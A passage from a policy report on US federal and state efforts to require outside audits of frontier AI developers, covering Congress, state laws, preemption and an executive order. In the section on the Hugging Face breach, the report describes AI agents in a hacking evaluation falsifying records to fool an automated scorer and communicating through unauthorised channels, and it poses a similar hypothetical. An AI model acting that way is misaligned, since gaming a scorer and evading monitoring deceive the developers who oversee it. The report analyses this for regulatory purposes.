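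The legislative record gives slightly better evidence. Industry lobbying did not win the broad preemption companies wanted, and the sponsors of the June draft narrowed its preemption provision after state lawmakers, safety groups and consumer groups objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan faced significant criticism over preemption before she published the draft. But the critics did not get an audit law either. Money may also have kept some proposals from appearing, which no filing would show.

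### The new majorities and their subpoenas

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. From January 2027 they will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Many may have been thinking about electricity bills, so the poll isn't clear evidence of support for audits.

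The new majorities can demand information without passing a law. Since *McGrain v. Daugherty* in 1927, the Supreme Court has recognised that Congress can compel private people to testify when it has a legitimate legislative purpose. A committee considering an audit bill would easily meet that test. Most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas alone, while Senate chairs usually need a committee vote or the senior minority member's agreement. Senator Ed Markey suggested on election night that there would be many subpoenas.

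Like the FTC, a committee could question OpenAI's staff about the 27 June alert. It could also obtain drafts of the investigators' report, or ask the six companies that signed the White House accord for their auditors' findings. A private confidentiality agreement is generally no defence against a congressional subpoena. Trade secrecy doesn't automatically protect a document either, although committees often agree to read sensitive material in private.

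A congressional subpoena has the same limits as an FTC demand when used to audit a model. Committees also have few staff who could interpret a training log, and they tend to investigate after something has gone wrong. If a company refuses to comply, the House or Senate can refer it for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. Either chamber can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that can take months or years.

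Some members of Congress want a permanent source of expertise. In November a bipartisan group formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help investigate malfunctions and advise Congress on the response. Like other caucuses, it has no subpoena power, so it will depend on companies' cooperation or on a committee willing to issue subpoenas.

### The votes and committees an audit law would need

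H.R. 9925 will expire with the old Congress on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, but the House had not passed the bill by the start of December.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. If every Democrat supported an audit bill, it would need four Republicans. Some may be willing, since in September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing compulsory testing of advanced AI through the Energy Department. Their proposal relies on a government programme, however, so senators who agree that outsiders should examine frontier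 models could still disagree about who should do it. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but Senate rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, which would probably rule out an audit duty.

Trump could veto whatever passes. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. With the current party numbers, that would take at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. He might accept an audit law that resembles the accord and replaces state rules. A bill with floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules, would be harder for him to sign because his administration has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trahan's revision therefore makes House Democrats more likely to support the bill, but it may make the Republicans whose votes it also needs less likely to do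 so.

Committee leaders are also competing for jurisdiction over AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but Semafor reported in November that some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader instead, and Schumer has not stated a position. A special panel could bring scattered expertise together, but the existing committees would probably still write the legislation, and several could delay it.

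None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but had doubts about how broad it would be. Butler hoped for new momentum but didn't expect a signed bill. Fiefia wasn't confident either, and planned to bring his own proposal back to the Utah legislature in its next session.

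## State audit laws and the federal effort to stop them

By December 2026, three states, California, New York and Illinois, had passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, starting in 2028. California has also passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. The Trump administration has tried to discourage such laws through lawsuits, funding conditions and direct pressure on legislators.

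### Audit duties that didn't survive

California came close to requiring audits in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Starting in 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted material, publish a redacted report and show the full one to the state attorney general on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it applied only to the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His veto message did not object specifically to the audit requirement.

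Wiener's next bill, SB 53, also included an audit requirement for a time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes amendments that added a yearly outside audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young audit industry time to grow. Legislators had removed the requirement by September, and the committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists it among the provisions cut to meet opponents' concerns. They also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Developers would have had to publish assessments of the risks from internal models, but the revised bill required only confidential summaries for the state.

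The first 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual audit, but the version the legislature passed that June did not. Governor Kathy Hochul still thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law.

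This history is only weak evidence that legislators disliked audits in particular, since they cut many other requirements at the same time. Illinois kept its audit requirement. Its legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July.

### What each law requires

| Law | Outside audit required? | What an auditor may see | Who gets the result | Maximum penalty | Start |
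|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | Whatever the developer allows | The developer, which must publish how far outsiders were involved | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | Whatever the developer allows | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, every year | Material for checking compliance, under the Act's access rules | State officials; the public gets a summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
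| SB 813 (California) | No | Whatever the developer allows | Depends on the contract | None for refusing an audit | State criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | No, but it regulates auditors | Whatever the client allows | The audited company | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | January 2029 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test its safeguards. With each new model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

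The law doesn't require a developer to use outside evaluators. A company could probably comply by explaining that it relies on its own staff and reporting that no outsiders took part. But a large developer must follow its own framework, so a promise of outside testing becomes legally enforceable once the company writes it into that framework. The company can later withdraw the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

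The state has no routine way to find out whether a developer keeps such promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but its description fits the text of SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but does not assign any outsider to check them.

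New York requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules. Both the office and the attorney general will have enforcement powers, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. An office with specialist staff might notice a misleading report that a general prosecutor would miss. This report's only source for the New York fines is a minor outlet, AlgeriaTech, whose *What the RAISE Act Does* puts them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

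Illinois's AI safety law requires a large developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls for compliance. This requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, the report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted version within 30 days.

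LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists access rules among the bill's audit provisions, but the auditor's task also limits what they can reasonably ask for. To check whether a company complies with its own framework, an auditor needs the framework, the test records and probably interviews with staff, but not necessarily new experiments or access to the model's weights. The audit therefore resembles the procedural review in Anthropic's 2025 framework more than the AAL-2 audits that Brundage and colleagues want for leading developers. A company that writes an undemanding framework and follows it should pass.

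### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organisation". The agency must consider applicants' expertise, methods and independence. An organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the findings. Each year the organisation must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

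The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says explicitly that no company has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. An early draft might have given developers more reason to do so. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model had caused injury, the law would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to rebut that presumption. The final law makes an audit performed to a recognised standard relevant to such a case, but not decisive. This is better for injured people, because a careless company can't rely so easily on a weak certificate, but it also gives developers less reason to choose an audit.

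AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the term would probably include a voluntary check on compliance with SB 53. A group that only tests a model for dangerous abilities probably wouldn't have to register.

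The law deals with some of the conflicts of interest that voluntary standards have missed. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work for a client. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit as the company's employee must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors also can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, which would rule out job talks like those METR disclosed during its review of Anthropic, if the law covered such a review. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so auditors can still join a client as soon as they finish a report.

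Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards are exempt from the detailed rules on independence and reporting. The exemption avoids duplication but favours accounting firms over small specialist nonprofits. The nonprofits would also have to pay registration fees, and the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

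The audit report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. But the report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, so the company can't present a narrow review as a complete one if a court or regulator later obtains the report.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53

SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

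1. Someone obtains, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

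No published account of the July breach reports that anyone was hurt, which rules out the types of incident that require death or injury. None puts the damage near $1 billion, the level at which SB 53 treats a loss of property as catastrophic.

The clause on deception is a closer match. Some agents falsified their records, and many communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the breach didn't qualify, partly because they read the clause as covering only behaviour outside an evaluation. But the clause excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one was designed to measure hacking, so the attorney general could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply. OpenAI still had reasonable grounds to think it had nothing to report, because the falsified records seemed meant for an automated scorer and the state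 would also have had to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Legislators chose this narrow definition. According to the September 2025 analysis, one concession to opponents was to limit some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. The vetoed SB 1047 might have covered the breach, because it would have required reports when a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A narrow definition saves the state from sorting through hundreds of minor failures, but it leaves out near misses, which officials could learn from before anyone is injured.

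The New York definition quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* closely matches California's. Illinois also follows California's definitions closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A similar breach in 2027 would probably go unreported in all three states unless the developer chose to disclose it. Even a mandatory report to California would not be public, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the public is to get an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

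### What outsiders can require of one developer

Suppose a company has $2 billion in annual revenue, has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and has customers in all three states. It releases one new model in January 2027 and another in 2028.

| Who is asking | January 2027 | During 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for the new model | Also a summary and redacted copy of the Illinois audit, once it is finished |
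| State officials | Critical incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois; also assessments of catastrophic risks, which all three laws require | Also the Illinois audit report |
| The company's Illinois auditor | Nothing, because the duty hasn't started | Evidence needed to check compliance |
| An evaluator the company hasn't hired | Nothing | Nothing |

In January 2027 an organisation such as METR couldn't use these laws to demand a document, an interview or an early copy of the model. A year later the company would have to admit an auditor, but it would choose which one and wouldn't have to admit anyone else. The audit takes time, so the public might not see a result until late 2028 or 2029.

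California's criteria for verification organisations are due the day the Illinois duty begins, and its register of auditors comes a year later. The first Illinois auditors may therefore start work before California has approved or registered anybody. Illinois doesn't require either credential, but a developer that wants a credentialed auditor might not find one in time.

Suppose that in 2028 the company's monitoring shows agents in a hacking test using an unauthorised message board, and the staff on duty let the test continue. If the framework requires staff to stop such a test, the auditor should report a violation, and the attorney general could seek a fine. If the framework doesn't mention the situation, the company has probably complied. The auditor also assesses the internal controls that keep the company within the law, but these may differ from the controls that keep its agents inside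 the test.

The fines are modest for a company of this size, which earns $1 million in less than five hours. If it refused to hire an auditor, the maximum fine for a first violation would be about equal to the estimated minimum price of an AAL-2 audit. A second refusal could bring a $3 million fine, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and only the attorney general can bring a case. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, particularly for companies that hope to sell shares.

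### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws in court. It suggests arguing mainly that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce and that existing federal rules already displace them.

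The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over from a $42 billion federal broadband programme after states have paid to build networks. It called on the FTC to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI systems to change truthful answers.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Federal law displaces state law when Congress passes a statute, or when an agency issues a valid rule under one. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made this argument within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The task force therefore has to persuade judges. In a case about audits, it would struggle to name a federal rule that the state law conflicts with, because no federal law covers audits of frontier AI.

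The funding condition can influence states before any court rules on it. A state could challenge it, because the Supreme Court has long held that Congress controls federal spending and must state the conditions on its grants clearly, and Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the broadband programme in 2021. But a case could take years, and a state that wants the money soon may weaken its AI bill instead.

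On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The draft describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". A policy statement tells companies how the agency reads the law but doesn't bind courts, and since 2024 federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The FTC's theory also fits audits poorly, because checking a company's safety records doesn't change its model's answers. A developer could therefore comply with the Illinois law without deceiving customers.

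### Utah and Colorado

The administration has also pressured individual states. In early 2026 Utah's legislature considered HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that minors were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers the right to sue.

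On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". A House committee passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast reports that the administration helped to stop it. The sequence makes that likely, although many bills fail in Utah's short sessions and the letter had no legal force. Three months later, the Democratic legislature in Illinois passed a stricter law. A Republican president's letter probably carries more weight with legislators from his own party, though two cases are weak evidence.

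Colorado's AI Act of 2024 focused on preventing discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, rather than on catastrophic risks. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department brought its own challenge. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

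The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's leaders already had doubts about the original law. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it, and in 2025 legislators had postponed its start. With the rewrite, the administration got a weaker law in Colorado without having to prove its legal theory.

### What courts have decided

By 29 November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling, so California's law remained in force and New York's and Illinois's were still due to take effect in January. Earlier court decisions give some idea of how a challenge to these laws might go.

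In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Under the ruling, a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how companies elsewhere do business. That helps states that regulate AI developers based outside their borders, although the justices disagreed about how to treat a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

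A free speech challenge may be a more serious threat to the disclosure rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could similarly argue that a compulsory safety framework forces it to state opinions about catastrophic risk. The state would answer that test results and security procedures are facts about a product. An audit report sent only to officials would probably be easier to defend than a published statement, but no court has considered the question for frontier AI.

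### The case for one national rule and the states' reply

Developers usually offer the same model across the country, so in practice a single state can set the rules for everyone. The Illinois law will affect models used by people in the other 49 states, who have no vote on it. Federal agencies also have classified information about cyber and biological threats that a state emergency office lacks. Supporters of a national rule add that each new law makes compliance harder. The industry association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

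Most of those laws do not concern auditing frontier developers. The three states that regulate these developers comprehensively share most of their definitions, thresholds and reporting duties, and DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging "de facto national standard" for transparency. Deadlines for incident reports differ, but a company can meet them all by meeting the shortest one. California and New York have already prepared for a national rule on incident reporting by allowing their officials to accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of the state's own.

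Audits could cause more duplication. If five states each required their own annual audit of six developers, auditors would produce 30 reports a year, many of them about the same tests. The fees would be small for the developers, but the work would occupy specialists in a field of only a few hundred people. States could reduce the problem by accepting one another's audits. SB 813 takes a step in this direction by directing California's agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable.

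State officials reply that they are acting because Congress hasn't. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks (Office of Sen. McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Newsom was more conciliatory when he signed the two bills, calling for "sustained action from every level of government" (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). Fiefia accepts that a patchwork of laws is a concern and co-chairs a national group of state lawmakers who are trying to coordinate their bills.

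The two sides are closer on audits than they appear from the lawsuits. A federal law with an audit requirement at least as strong as Illinois's would give developers a single rule and the states most of what they want. The dispute is mainly over whether states should give up their laws before a federal requirement like that is working. Congress has until the end of 2027 to act before the Illinois requirement takes effect. If it passed the FRONTIER Act with the July version of section 9(b), it could cancel the country's only audit requirement for frontier developers before anyone had carried out an audit under it.
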